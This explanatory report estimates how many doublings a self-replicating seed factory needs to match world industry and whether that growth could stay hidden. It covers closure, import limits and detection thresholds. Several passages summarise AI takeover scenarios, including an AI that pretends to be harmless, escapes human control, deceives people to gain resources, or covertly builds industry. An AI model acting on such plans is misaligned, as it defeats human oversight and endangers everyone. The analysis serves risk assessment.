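# From Seed Factory to World Industry: How Many Doublings It Takes and Whether the Growth Could Stay Hidden

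## What a seed factory is, and the claim that one could grow unseen

A seed factory is a small set of machines that can build more machines like itself and so grow into a large industry. Nobody has built one. The idea has a long history in mathematics and space engineering. Since the 1990s it has also come up in arguments about war and artificial intelligence (AI), because a stock of machines that keeps copying itself becomes very large after fairly few rounds. Some writers conclude that the owner of such a factory could grow it in secret until it rivalled the industry of whole countries, and that everyone else would find out too late.

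Imagine ten tonnes of equipment at a remote site: a digger, a furnace, some machine tools, a few robot arms, solar panels and the computers that run it all. The machines dig up ore, smelt it, cut parts and put them together, and after a year they have built a second ten-tonne set. Both sets then do the same, so there are four after the second year. After ten years the site holds about 10,000 tonnes of machinery, roughly the weight of the Eiffel Tower, and after twenty it holds about ten million tonnes.

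Living things already grow by copying themselves. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats that as a hint of how fast industry could expand at its peak, since machines would not be held back by the predators, diseases and scarce fuel that limit wild populations. The comparison shows that fast copying breaks no law of nature, but it is a weak guide to how fast a factory could copy itself when it has to run furnaces and make computer chips.

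Robots already help make robots, but that is some way short of a seed factory. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH began production at a plant in Liuzhou with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, where robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*. The plant does not produce other plants, and robot makers also depend on outside suppliers for motors, gears and sensors. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, but this is growth in an ordinary product that relies on human workers and a worldwide supply chain. They expect robots building robots to matter only after a large number of capable ones are at work.

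Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that replication would more plausibly be done by an array of machines in a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, than by a single robot copying itself. A seed factory is the smallest such array that works. Its closure is the share of its own parts and materials, by mass, that it can make itself rather than get from suppliers.

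### The arithmetic of doubling

If the seed has mass m and the finished industry has mass M, the number of doublings N between them follows from

M = m × 2^N, or equivalently N = log₂(M/m).

Going from ten tonnes to ten million is a factor of a million, and so takes about twenty doublings.

The stock of machines grows continuously at a growth rate of g per year. After t years the stock is m × e^(gt), and its doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.69/g. A growth rate of 0.69 per year gives a doubling time of one year, and 0.35 gives two years. At 0.03, a respectable rate for a national economy, doubling takes 23 years.

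The number of doublings needed doesn't depend on how long each one takes. A factory might double faster as its designs improved, then more slowly when it ran short of ore or electricity, but this would change only the dates at which it reached each size.

Most of the growth comes at the end, which matters for concealment. The industry is half its final size one doubling before the finish, and about a thousandth of it ten doublings before. In the twenty-year example, the site therefore spends its first ten years below 0.1% of its final mass, and an observer who visited in year ten would see one fairly large industrial plant.

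Size matters in these arguments because it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's page *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage required changes over time, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the winner perhaps has to be safe from every existing and future attack.

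It is unclear how large a lead in production would meet that standard. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, so a two-year head start would mean four times the production. A fourfold lead is a large advantage in a long war of attrition, but it might matter little against a country with nuclear missiles. People still disagree about whether even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945 was a decisive advantage.

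### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann did the first serious work on machine reproduction, in the years after the Second World War. One old objection held that a machine could not copy itself, even in principle, because it would need a description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

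Von Neumann's first design, the kinematic machine, avoids the regress. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes it as a device that moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, with instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape specifies, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together in order. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape into the offspring and switches it on. The tape has to describe only the body, because the machine copies the tape without interpreting it.

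Von Neumann thought his kinematic machine too informal to convince a determined sceptic. At the suggestion of his colleague Stan Ulam, he moved to a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states and responding only to its neighbours. He proved that a pattern in this grid able to build any pattern of its kind could also build itself. The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but it leaves out most of the engineering, because both designs assume that building material is already available. The kinematic machine in particular is supplied with finished components, and making those is most of what industry does.

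NASA's engineers took up that missing part in a ten-week summer study in 1980. Their chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposed an automated factory on the Moon that would start from a hundred-ton "seed", use lunar soil as raw material, and build copies of itself under remote control. The chapter already uses most of the later vocabulary, including "closure". Its openly stated purpose was to add to the world's industrial output without using up more of the Earth's energy and resources.

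Gubrud (1997) later made the military version of this claim in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which considers molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. States with such machines could keep "doubling and redoubling" the threat they posed to their neighbours. In a race between two such states, a side that fell one generation of copying behind would be outnumbered about two to one, and Gubrud thought a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. A weaker side might therefore start building early and in secret, then feel pressure to attack once its rivals noticed.

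That is close to the modern claim, but Gubrud did not expect any single country to get far ahead, because research on the technology was spread over many countries and being a few years early would cost far more than being on time. Gubrud also observed, in a remark that matters more now than it did then, that any fully automated production system is potentially self-replicating, even without assemblers, although the cycle would be much slower with ordinary bulk manufacturing.

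In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, added an argument about suppliers. A firm with better software still buys its chips and electricity from others, so its progress depends on theirs and spreads to them. A group whose machines made everything they needed could reinvest its gains privately and compound its lead alone. But Yudkowsky also noted that self-replication comes in degrees. A factory may make half of itself, or 90%, or everything but the chips. Countries developing such factories in parallel would be only a small step apart, and there might be no moment when one of them suddenly had a factory that could make all of itself.

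The takeover scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a period of secrecy. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, the AI first becomes very capable by improving itself. It then prepares covertly, making plans, pretending to be harmless and escaping human control if it has to, before it acts openly. During the covert phase, it mainly conceals its intentions. Hiding a growing industry is a much more physical task, so the plausibility of hiding intentions does not show that an industry could be hidden.

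The latest writing does not rely on exotic machinery. Binder estimates a one-year doubling time by assuming American production methods of 2017, with AI and robots replacing the workers and no other new technology. Forethought also estimates about a year for the first doublings. If these estimates are roughly right, ordinary industrial statistics can help answer the question, even before we know whether molecular assemblers would work.

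### The claim in four premises

In an exchange on the discussion site LessWrong, one writer warned that "if you can hide, you can amass resources exponentially", given self-replicating production facilities and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do the intellectual work people do) capable of improving itself. The post behind the exchange, Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), describes a scenario in which many people come to own AIs that follow orders, and somebody eventually orders one to "hide, set up self-replicating manufacturing", develop new weapons and take over. If a hidden factory is too easy to find, Herd suggests building underground or, if that fails, far from Earth. Others in the exchange doubted that such growth would favour the attacker over the defender.

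Laid out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. A small seed can copy itself from raw materials and energy, with little or no outside supply.
2. It doubles fast enough to reach a decisive size before anyone else gets there.
3. It stays unnoticed until late in its growth.
4. By then, others cannot stop it.

All four premises have to be true, and they are not independent. A seed with poor closure must keep buying what it cannot make, and its orders grow as fast as it does, so weakness in the first premise also weakens the third. Fast growth supports the fourth, because each doubling after discovery takes less time. But it may weaken the third, because a fast-growing factory has to move more ore and use more power each month than a slow-growing one of the same size.

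"Late" in the third premise is also ambiguous. In the twenty-doubling example, an industry at a thousandth of its final size is still early by mass but already halfway through its growing time.

### Whose factory?

The claim changes a good deal depending on who the actor is. In Herd's version a human owner, who might be a government or a handful of people, gives the orders, while in Bostrom's the AI works for itself.

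A state has by far the easiest start. It need not begin with ten tonnes, because it can assign existing mines, power stations and machine shops to the project. It can also close off territory and keep inspectors out, but its rivals already watch it. A state might also not bother to hide. Binder's argument about head starts also applies to a country that automates openly while others hesitate. In that case the third premise is unnecessary, and the conclusion depends on whether the others can catch up or otherwise respond.

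A company or small group would have much further to grow. Participants in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Growth in size alone would take a little over thirteen doublings to produce that gain. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the target was too high, since an actor might only need to be stronger than the armed forces that could oppose it.

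Christiano's second point, which seems more serious for a private owner, was that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have governments seize its assets than to seize theirs. A company has to hide from foreign governments and also from its own, which can send the police. Grace made a similar point about the atomic bomb. The United States could perhaps have used it to dominate the world in 1945, but a small group inside the project would have found that very hard.

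An AI system acting on its own begins with no land, legal standing or machines, and has to get the first of each through people it deceives or pays, or through equipment it already controls. But it may not need a secret site. If companies and governments openly build automated factories and let AI run them, everyone can see the machinery, and the only hidden fact is whom it will obey. Satellites and trade records can measure an industry's size but can't reveal that fact, so a finding that large factories are hard to hide would make the secret site much less plausible but would barely affect the plausibility of this other route.

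### The order of the estimate

To test the claim, an analyst first counts the doublings needed to grow from the seed's mass to a target size, at which the new industry would be decisive or at least equal some existing industry. The analyst then estimates the doubling time using evidence from real factories, and calculates the date of each doubling and the industry's size on that date, in tonnes of machinery and megawatts of power.

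An outsider might notice the factory's size through its signatures, the observable effects of an activity, such as heat, light, exhaust gases, lorry traffic and purchases. Every method of observation has a detection threshold, the smallest size it can distinguish from the surroundings. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 tonnes and the finish line is ten million. The ten-tonne seed crosses the threshold after ten doublings and has ten still to go. If observers recognise what it is at once, the warning time is ten years with a doubling time of one year, and ten months with a doubling time of one month.

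## Choosing the finish line and counting the doublings

In the doubling formula, the finished industry's mass M is harder to choose than the seed's mass m. "As big as world industry" could mean the world's machines, the machines plus the buildings, dams and pipelines that serve them, or everything people have built and still use. The largest of these weighs more than eighty times as much as the smallest.

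*From extraction to end-uses and waste management* (Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues, 2024) estimates that everything people had built weighed 1,093 gigatonnes (Gt, or billions of tonnes) in 2016. Roads made up 313 Gt, homes 290 Gt, civil engineering works such as dams and harbours 243 Gt, and non-residential buildings 234 Gt. All machinery, fixed and mobile, came to only 13 Gt, a figure that also includes short-lived products. *The Anthropocene by the Numbers* (Chure, Banks and colleagues, 2021) calculates that human-made materials now weigh about as much as all living matter on Earth, measured by dry weight.

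*Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the best figure for machines alone. It estimates the world's stock at 7.3 Gt in 2019, up from 3.3 Gt in 2000. This figure counts the metal used to make the machines, including scrap lost in the supply chain, so it may overstate the metal in them, but it excludes plastic, glass, rubber and household appliances. "Machinery" here includes lorries, computers and some furniture.

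### The count

To work out N on a calculator, divide the ordinary base-10 logarithm of M/m by 0.301. From a one-tonne seed to 13 Gt, the sum is

N = log₂(13,000,000,000) = 10.11 / 0.301 ≈ 33.6.

The other combinations follow in the same way.

| Finish line | Mass (Gt) | Doublings from 1 tonne | From 100 tonnes | From 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal used to make machinery (Jiang and colleagues) | 7.3 | 32.8 | 26.1 | 19.5 |
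| Machinery and short-lived products (Wiedenhofer and colleagues) | 13 | 33.6 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| The same, plus non-residential buildings and civil engineering | 490 | 38.8 | 32.2 | 25.5 |
| Everything built | 1,093 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 |

Forty doublings is a lot by historical standards. Between 1900 and 2010 the world's stock of built things grew 23-fold, to 800 Gt, according to an earlier estimate announced by the University of Klagenfurt. That is about 4.5 doublings in 110 years.

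Large errors in the estimated masses change the count relatively little. Since log₂ 10 is 3.3, a seed ten times heavier than expected lowers the count by 3.3 doublings, and a world industry ten times heavier raises it by the same amount. If the smallest workable factory could weigh anywhere from 100 to 10,000 tonnes, the count is uncertain by 6.6 doublings, in a total of between 20 and 33.

The choice of M still matters. Raising it from 13 Gt to the mass of everything built adds 6.4 doublings. For a 10,000-tonne seed, that is nearly a third more doublings, and nearly a third more time if every doubling takes equally long. The extra doublings also come at the end, when the industry is largest and hardest to hide.

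Suppose outsiders would notice the industry once it reached a million tonnes. It would then need 13.7 more doublings to reach 13 Gt, or 20.1 to reach the mass of everything humans have built. The seed's size doesn't change either number, because a smaller seed only adds doublings at the beginning, when there is little to see. The choice of finish line therefore matters more to an argument about secrecy than the choice of seed.

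The most common mistake is probably to count different things in the seed and the finish line. If the seed's ten tonnes are all machines, the finish line should be the mass of the world's machines. Using the 490 Gt that includes buildings and civil works adds 5.2 unjustified doublings. The 490 Gt is also a loose measure of industry, since non-residential buildings include schools, hospitals and hotels. A factory that needs halls, foundations and access roads does have to build them, but then the seed should include their weight too.

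Another complication is that the finish line moves. Going by the figures of Jiang and colleagues, the world's machinery has been doubling about every 17 years. If the seed's doubling time is T and the world's is W, the number of doublings needed to catch up is

N / (1 − T/W).

With T at one year, a one-tonne seed needs 34.9 doublings to overtake the world's machinery, only slightly more than the 32.8 it would need if the target were fixed. With T at five years, it needs about 47 doublings, which take more than two centuries. Nobody should take a forecast of world industry over two centuries seriously, but the formula shows that counting towards a fixed target is safe only if the seed grows much faster than the world's machinery.

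### How well anyone knows these masses

Researchers estimate the mass of the world's buildings and infrastructure in one of two ways. In the top-down method, they start with statistics on each country's yearly production and trade of materials such as cement, steel and timber. They add up everything that went into use and subtract what should have worn out by now, given assumed lifetimes. In the bottom-up method, they count the structures themselves, in units such as square metres of floor, kilometres of road or megawatts of power station, and multiply each count by a typical weight per unit.

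Top-down estimates depend on old records, which can be incomplete. Streeck (2022), in *Triangulation of stock-flow indicators of material cycles from MESSAGEix and industrial ecology*, found that the bricks recorded as used in the US since 1870 came to less than 60% of a bottom-up estimate of the bricks in buildings still standing. Bottom-up estimates depend on the assumed weight per unit, which for some materials in North America differed between studies by a factor of up to 33.

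A further problem with the 13 Gt for machinery is that production statistics record how much steel a country made, but mostly not whether it ended up in a bridge or a lathe. Researchers divide it up using data on shipments between industries, but data in tonnes are scarce, so they often have to use money values instead. Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues describe results based on money values as highly uncertain in *Modelling economy-wide material stocks of buildings, infrastructure and machinery*.

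Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues (2025) compared 32 studies in *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* and found that the highest estimate of the global material stock in a given use was typically about twice the lowest. The gap was a factor of 1.6 for roads and seven for non-residential buildings. A factor of two is one doubling and a factor of seven is 2.8, so even the largest of these disagreements would move the finish line less than a tenfold error in the seed would.

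Few researchers have studied machinery at the global level, so a cross-check is useful. *Material circularity strategies in the stock-flow-service nexus of buildings, transport, electricity, machinery* (van Engelenburg, Berrill and colleagues, 2026) has the newest bottom-up count, 81 tonnes of built material per person, against 145 tonnes in the top-down estimate by Wiedenhofer and colleagues. The lower count probably misses some gravel and sand, and it leaves out some industrial and military concrete. Buildings and transport infrastructure make up 97.5% of the 81 tonnes. The remaining two tonnes or so per person are machines, vehicles, appliances, furniture and the electricity system, which total roughly 16 Gt for eight billion people.

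The three estimates for roughly "the world's machinery" are 7.3, 13 and 16 Gt, a span of 1.1 doublings. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover different things and van Engelenburg and colleagues used some of Jiang and colleagues' data. Even so, a true figure ten times higher or lower would be surprising. Growing from one tonne of machines to the mass of the world's machines seems to take 33 doublings, give or take about two.

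### Other yardsticks

An analyst could also set the finish line by what industry makes or consumes each year. The world produced 1.85 billion tonnes of steel in 2025 (Jardim, 2026, *Global steel production declined by 2% in 2025*). An industry that doubles every year has to build its own mass in new machines every year. If those machines are mostly steel, an industry that weighs about 1.85 billion tonnes will need as much steel each year as the world now makes. Reaching that mass from one tonne takes 30.8 doublings.

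The new industry would overtake the world's machine builders even earlier. Jiang and colleagues estimate that building machinery used about 0.7 Gt of metal in 2019. An industry doubling every year would add machines at that rate after 29.4 doublings, when its stock was still only a tenth of the world's. Most of the world's machines were built over decades, while nearly all of the new industry's would be only a few years old. This early lead in output shrinks if the doubling time is longer.

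Measuring by electricity use gives a similar number of doublings. World demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to figures from the think-tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That is an average of 3.6 terawatts. If a one-tonne seed draws one kilowatt and its descendants need as much power per tonne, they match world electricity use after 31.8 doublings. If the seed draws ten kilowatts, they match it 3.3 doublings sooner. Counting all energy, including fuel burned directly, raises the target to the 18 to 20 terawatts that Chure and colleagues give for humanity, and adds roughly two and a half doublings.

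For many purposes, a seed factory's output would only need to match the industry of one great power, not the whole world. Whether that would be decisive is a separate question. Jiang and colleagues estimate that China's machinery contains 2.3 Gt of metal, that of the United States 1.1 Gt and Germany's 0.2 Gt. A one-tonne seed would match Germany after 27.6 doublings, the United States after 30.0 and China after 31.1.

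The gap between countries depends heavily on the measure used. China made 960.8 million tonnes of steel in 2025, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), while Jardim gives 82 million for the United States. The two countries are 3.6 doublings apart in steel output but only 1.1 apart in their stocks of machinery. A country's stock includes machines it bought years ago or from abroad, whereas its steel output is only what it makes now. Steel output may be the better guide for a long war in which both sides must replace their losses.

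The doublings can also be counted in money, using the price of the seed and the value of the world's machinery instead of their masses. This tends to give a lower count, because the seed would probably cost more per tonne than the average machine. If it cost ten times as much per tonne, the count would fall by 3.3 doublings.

But money values can understate how much machinery exists, because accountants write machines down faster than owners scrap them. A car may lose half its value in five years, yet most cars are still on the road after that. Jiang and colleagues found that the physical stock of machinery in the United States, Japan and Germany was two to three times what the depreciated accounts implied, a difference of 1 to 1.6 doublings. Prices would also be a poor guide to an industry that could copy its own machines, since the machines would presumably become cheap as they became plentiful.

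### When mass misleads

Mass is a fair measure only when the new industry has much the same mix of equipment as the old one. Almost any tonne of concrete can replace another, but no amount of concrete can do the work of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. If every lithography machine in the world disappeared tomorrow, the total for machinery would still round to 13 Gt, but the production of advanced chips would stop.

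An industry could therefore reach the finish line by weight and still be unable to do much of what the world's industry does. Ten billion tonnes of diggers, furnaces and solar panels would not match an economy that also makes chips, medicines and jet engines. Weight can also understate what an industry can do. Machines that worked day and night instead of a single eight-hour shift would do three times as much per tonne, so the new industry would match the old one's output 1.6 doublings early.

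More machinery has not always meant proportionally more output either. Jiang and colleagues found that a 1% increase in machinery went with an increase in economic value of about 0.8% in manufacturing and less than 0.5% in mining and farming. If the manufacturing ratio held, doubling a country's manufacturing machinery would raise the value of its output by about 74%.

That probably understates what a seed factory could do. A mining company that buys more trucks still has the same ore body and workforce. A seed factory would copy its robots and computers along with everything else, so its workforce would grow too, and its output should grow more nearly in proportion to its mass, at least until it runs short of good ore, land or sunlight.

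### Starting from existing industry

All the counts so far begin with a small seed, but a state could start with far more. Suppose a government controls 10% of the world's machinery, about 0.7 Gt, and can use all of it to build more machinery. That stock would need to grow tenfold to match the world's present total, which takes only 3.3 doublings. A one-tonne seed doubling at the same rate would grow to ten tonnes in that time.

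Some real countries are closer than that. China's 2.3 Gt is almost a third of the world total, so it is 1.7 doublings away from matching the present world stock. The United States is 2.7 doublings away and Germany 5.2.

These numbers understate how many doublings the state would need, partly because much of a country's machinery cannot make other machinery. Only about 40% of the world's machinery, measured by the emissions from producing it, is in mining and manufacturing, according to Jiang and colleagues. Most of the rest is in services, transport, farming and utilities. A state that could use only its mining and manufacturing equipment, but still aimed to reach the world total for all machinery, would need 1.3 more doublings, or 4.6 in all.

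Machines also wear out. In rich countries over the past decade, replacing old equipment has taken at least 80% of investment in machinery, leaving at most 20% for growth. A government could raise the growth share for a time by letting old machines run down or by cutting what its people consume, but either would be hard to hide.

A secret programme would more likely divert a small part of the country's industry and leave the rest running as usual. If our government with a 10% share diverted 1% of its machines by weight, the programme would begin with about 7 million tonnes, or a thousandth of the world's stock. It would need ten doublings, which is three times as many as with full conversion but 23 fewer than a one-tonne seed needs.

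China's growth between 2000 and 2019 is a precedent for growth on the scale of full conversion. By the same estimates, its machinery per person grew eightfold, which is three doublings in 19 years. Its total stock of machinery went from well under half that of the United States to twice as much, and everyone who traded with China could see the growth.

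## How small a factory can be and still copy itself

A count of 33 doublings from one tonne of machines to the world's stock is useful only if a one-tonne factory could copy itself. In a 1980 chapter reissued as *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), NASA's engineers wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown, and nobody has settled the question since. No complete design has been built, and the smallest designs are small mainly because they leave out something large that the factory would need.

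### What closure demands

A factory with 96% closure makes 96 kg of every 100 kg that goes into its copy and gets the other 4 kg from elsewhere. Engineers call the parts it brings in "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that a body needs but can't make. The survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. It also distinguishes closure of matter from closure of energy and of information. A factory controlled from a distant data centre lacks information closure, but a percentage by mass doesn't show this because instructions weigh nothing.

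Making every part of the machines is not enough. As *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out, the factory must also make every tool that it uses to make those parts. Each gap in the list calls for another machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, r new parts that were not yet on the list. If the list starts with n parts, its final length is

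n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r), provided r is below 1.

At r = 0.5 the list doubles, and at 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or above the list never ends, so no finite factory can copy itself. Using fewer kinds of part lowers both n and r, and may help more than shrinking the machines.

The factory must also make its parts fast enough. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) sets out a plan for a lunar industry. The 3D printers on the market at the time could lay down 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour, and at that speed one generation of equipment could take up to ten years to build the next. The paper assumes faster printers, and suggests printing moulds and casting the parts in metal.

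NASA's design has the fullest inventory of what goes inside.

| Part of the lunar factory | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing and refining | 15.3–76.4 |
| Casting, machining and electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and internal transport | 6.1–7.2 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Computers and navigation beacons | 3.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

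Refining is the heaviest item at the upper end of the range. The lower total is probably too low, because its 0.1 tonnes for casting, machining and electronics can't include the chip-making plant, which Freitas and Merkle put at seven tonnes. A factory on Earth might weigh somewhat less, since it could stand on ordinary ground and draw power from a grid.

Closure also depends on how many chemical elements the machines contain. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. Full closure took 2,984 kg with the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, but 45 kg with a design that used 18. In every case they examined, 90% closure took 2 to 14 kg, so most of the soil was needed for the last 10%. Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, but no single site has all of them.

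### The main designs

NASA's team set the mass of its seed factory at 100 tonnes mostly by choice rather than calculation. The figure matched the payload of roughly four Apollo missions and fell within the range of 15 to 107 tonnes that others had estimated for lunar factories able to copy only part of themselves. Several subsystems were also close to the size below which they would stop shrinking in proportion to the factory. The team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, but allowed for control from Earth. The one-year copying time was also a trial assumption.

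In the study's most striking forecast, output reaches about four billion tonnes a year after 18 years. This assumes that all the machines work together on each new copy and use each piece as soon as it is ready, which cuts the doubling time from a year to about eight months. If each unit builds only its own copy, output in the same table is 13 million tonnes a year.

Metzger and colleagues start smaller, with 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, printers and other equipment, and three humanoid robots. This set can't copy itself. It builds a second generation out of poor alloys, which make the equipment 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Later generations improve until the sixth makes everything it needs. Earth supplies whole robots and electronics at first, then only the chips, and finally nothing.

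The plan requires launching 12 tonnes to the Moon in its slow version and 41 tonnes in its fast one. In the slow version, the lunar equipment stays near 100 tonnes for several generations and weighs 156 tonnes by the time it needs nothing from Earth, so the factory that can copy itself is much heavier than the 12 tonnes launched. Metzger and colleagues take the 100-tonne plateau as support for NASA's figure, but this support is fairly weak, since the plateau appears only because they halved the production rate to save on launches.

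The Autofac, a recent proposal for a self-reproducing machine shop, is far smaller. It is a metal shed one metre on each side that weighs 50 kg and contains robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of normal scale. Its designer estimates that a machinist needs about a year to build the contents of a machine shop. Tools at a fifth of the scale should finish each job five times faster, and working around the clock should make the work another four times faster. The designer then doubles the time because the robots are clumsy, which gives an estimate of five weeks per copy.

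The Autofac turns a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies into a copy of itself. By this report's definition, its closure is close to zero because all of its material comes from outside. Steel makes up 92% of the package, so closure could rise to about that level if the Autofacs built their own steel mill. The designer guesses that a mill should melt at least a cubic metre of steel at a time, or nearly eight tonnes, and that one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. At 50 kg each, those Autofacs would weigh 750 tonnes, so a seed that includes a mill might weigh hundreds of tonnes.

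| Design | Starting mass | Closure | Time per copy or generation | Outside supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 100% of materials (a goal) | 1 year | Perhaps control from Earth |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, 12–41 tonnes in all | Rises to 100% by the sixth generation | 2 years | Robots and electronics at first |
| Autofac | 50 kg | Near 0%, or about 92% with a steel mill | 5 weeks | Electronics, lubricant, remote computing |

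Freitas and Merkle looked for a general relation between size and speed. They plotted 126 living species and nine real or proposed machines, and drew the trendline

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. A replicator 1,000 times heavier takes 5.6 times as long to copy itself. The formula gives ten years for a 100-tonne factory, ten times NASA's assumption. Individual designs vary widely: a 443-tonne space probe would take 53.7 years, while the 20 kg "auxons" proposed by Lackner and Wendt would take under five months. Nearly all the points are living things, so the line is weak evidence about factories.

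### What people have built

Laboratory robots have copied themselves from ready-made parts. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a robot that found six subsystems laid out in a partly structured space and joined them into a working copy of itself. The robot did not make the motors and circuits in those subsystems. This is close to von Neumann's kinematic machine, which assembles a copy of itself from a sea of components.

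Plans for factories where robots help build robots date back to at least 1980, when the Japanese firm FANUC announced a plant in which robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisory staff, as Freitas and Zachary reported at the time. *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (Electrical Technology, 2026) reports that the Chinese company XPENG began automated production of its IRON humanoids in October 2026. A month earlier, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) described a similar effort by the firm Agile Robots. Like UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, these factories use robots for some of the work but do not make their own buildings, machine tools or chips.

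Metalworking is also becoming more automated. The start-up 1872, founded by former SpaceX engineers, has raised $15 million and plans a prototype factory for 2027 where robots will weld steel structures for data centres and nuclear reactors (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Бывшие инженеры SpaceX строят роботизированный завод для стальных деталей*). Its target is 80% autonomy, meaning the share of the work done without people. A plant could reach that target while still buying all its steel.

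NASA's team proposed a series of demonstrations for robots that copy themselves. After the robots have learned to assemble copies from finished parts, they receive only bars, sheets and ingots, and must make every part themselves, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In the last phase they receive only ore and soil. The team expected each of these steps to be much harder than the one before, and the plants of 2026 have not reached the first of them.

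### How bought parts add up

If a factory's closure is c, its total imports while it grows from mass m to mass M are

imports = (1 − c) × (M − m).

The mass imported each year is (1 − c) times the mass added that year. Since the added mass grows exponentially, so do the imports, with the same doubling time as the factory.

| Closure | Imports for growth to 1 million tonnes | Imports for growth to 13 Gt |
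|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes |
| 96% | 40,000 tonnes | 520 million tonnes |
| 99% | 10,000 tonnes | 130 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 13 million tonnes |

Half of each total falls in the last doubling. At 96% closure and a doubling time of one year, the final year of growth to 13 Gt would take 260 million tonnes of imported parts. That is more than a third of the metal that Jiang and colleagues estimate the world used to build machinery in 2019. Suppliers could deliver that much only by expanding hugely themselves, so a factory with 96% closure can't outgrow world industry unless its suppliers grow too.

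The Autofac's designer imagines a billion of the machines on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic within three years. Each needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, containing electronics and other parts that aren't steel. A billion packs weigh a million tonnes, and other factories would have to make them at an exponentially rising rate. In the lunar plan, electronics are about 390 kg of the first 7.7 tonnes, or 5%. Metzger and colleagues found that launching just the chips would become too expensive within a few decades, so they included chip-printing machines.

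A limit on imports turns exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose a secret programme can buy only 1,000 tonnes of parts a year without attracting attention. At 96% closure, that is enough for 25,000 tonnes of new machinery a year. A factory that doubles annually reaches this limit when it weighs 25,000 tonnes. From then on it adds 25,000 tonnes a year, so it needs 39 more years to reach a million tonnes, compared with a little over five if it had kept doubling. The programme could stockpile parts beforehand, but it would have to guess correctly which parts its later machines would need.

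These calculations somewhat understate how much a factory must import, because they leave out replacements for imported parts that wear out. Measuring closure by mass can also hide how much a factory depends on its suppliers. Chips are a tiny fraction of a robot's weight, but the robot can't work without them, so a supplier who cut off the last 0.1% could stop a factory with 99.9% closure.

### Is a one-tonne seed credible?

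Nothing in physics rules out a microscopic factory that copies itself. Biologists at a workshop described by Freitas and Merkle concluded that a free-living cell needs only 250 to 450 kinds of protein and could fit inside a sphere 250 to 300 nanometres wide. But cells build themselves by chemistry in water, and nobody knows how to make furnaces or motors that way.

For ordinary machines, the best argument for a small seed is that smaller tools have less distance to move. A small factory can therefore copy itself many times while a large one makes a single copy, and build full-sized equipment only at the end. Designers can also use fewer kinds of parts and materials. The Autofac would use four sizes of machine screw, and steel wherever it will do, even where plastic would be cheaper. Some equipment has already become lighter. NASA allowed 4.4 tonnes for mining robots, while Metzger and colleagues,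 drawing on field tests of lunar excavators, allow about 0.4 tonnes for a swarm of five.

Other processes don't shrink so well. A small batch of molten steel has more surface for its volume than a large one, so it loses heat faster. The smallest practical version of the acid-leaching plant in NASA's design weighs about a tonne, and the factory needs two of them. Those two plants alone exceed a one-tonne limit, without counting diggers, lathes or solar panels. Chip-making is worse still, since it takes tonnes of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips.

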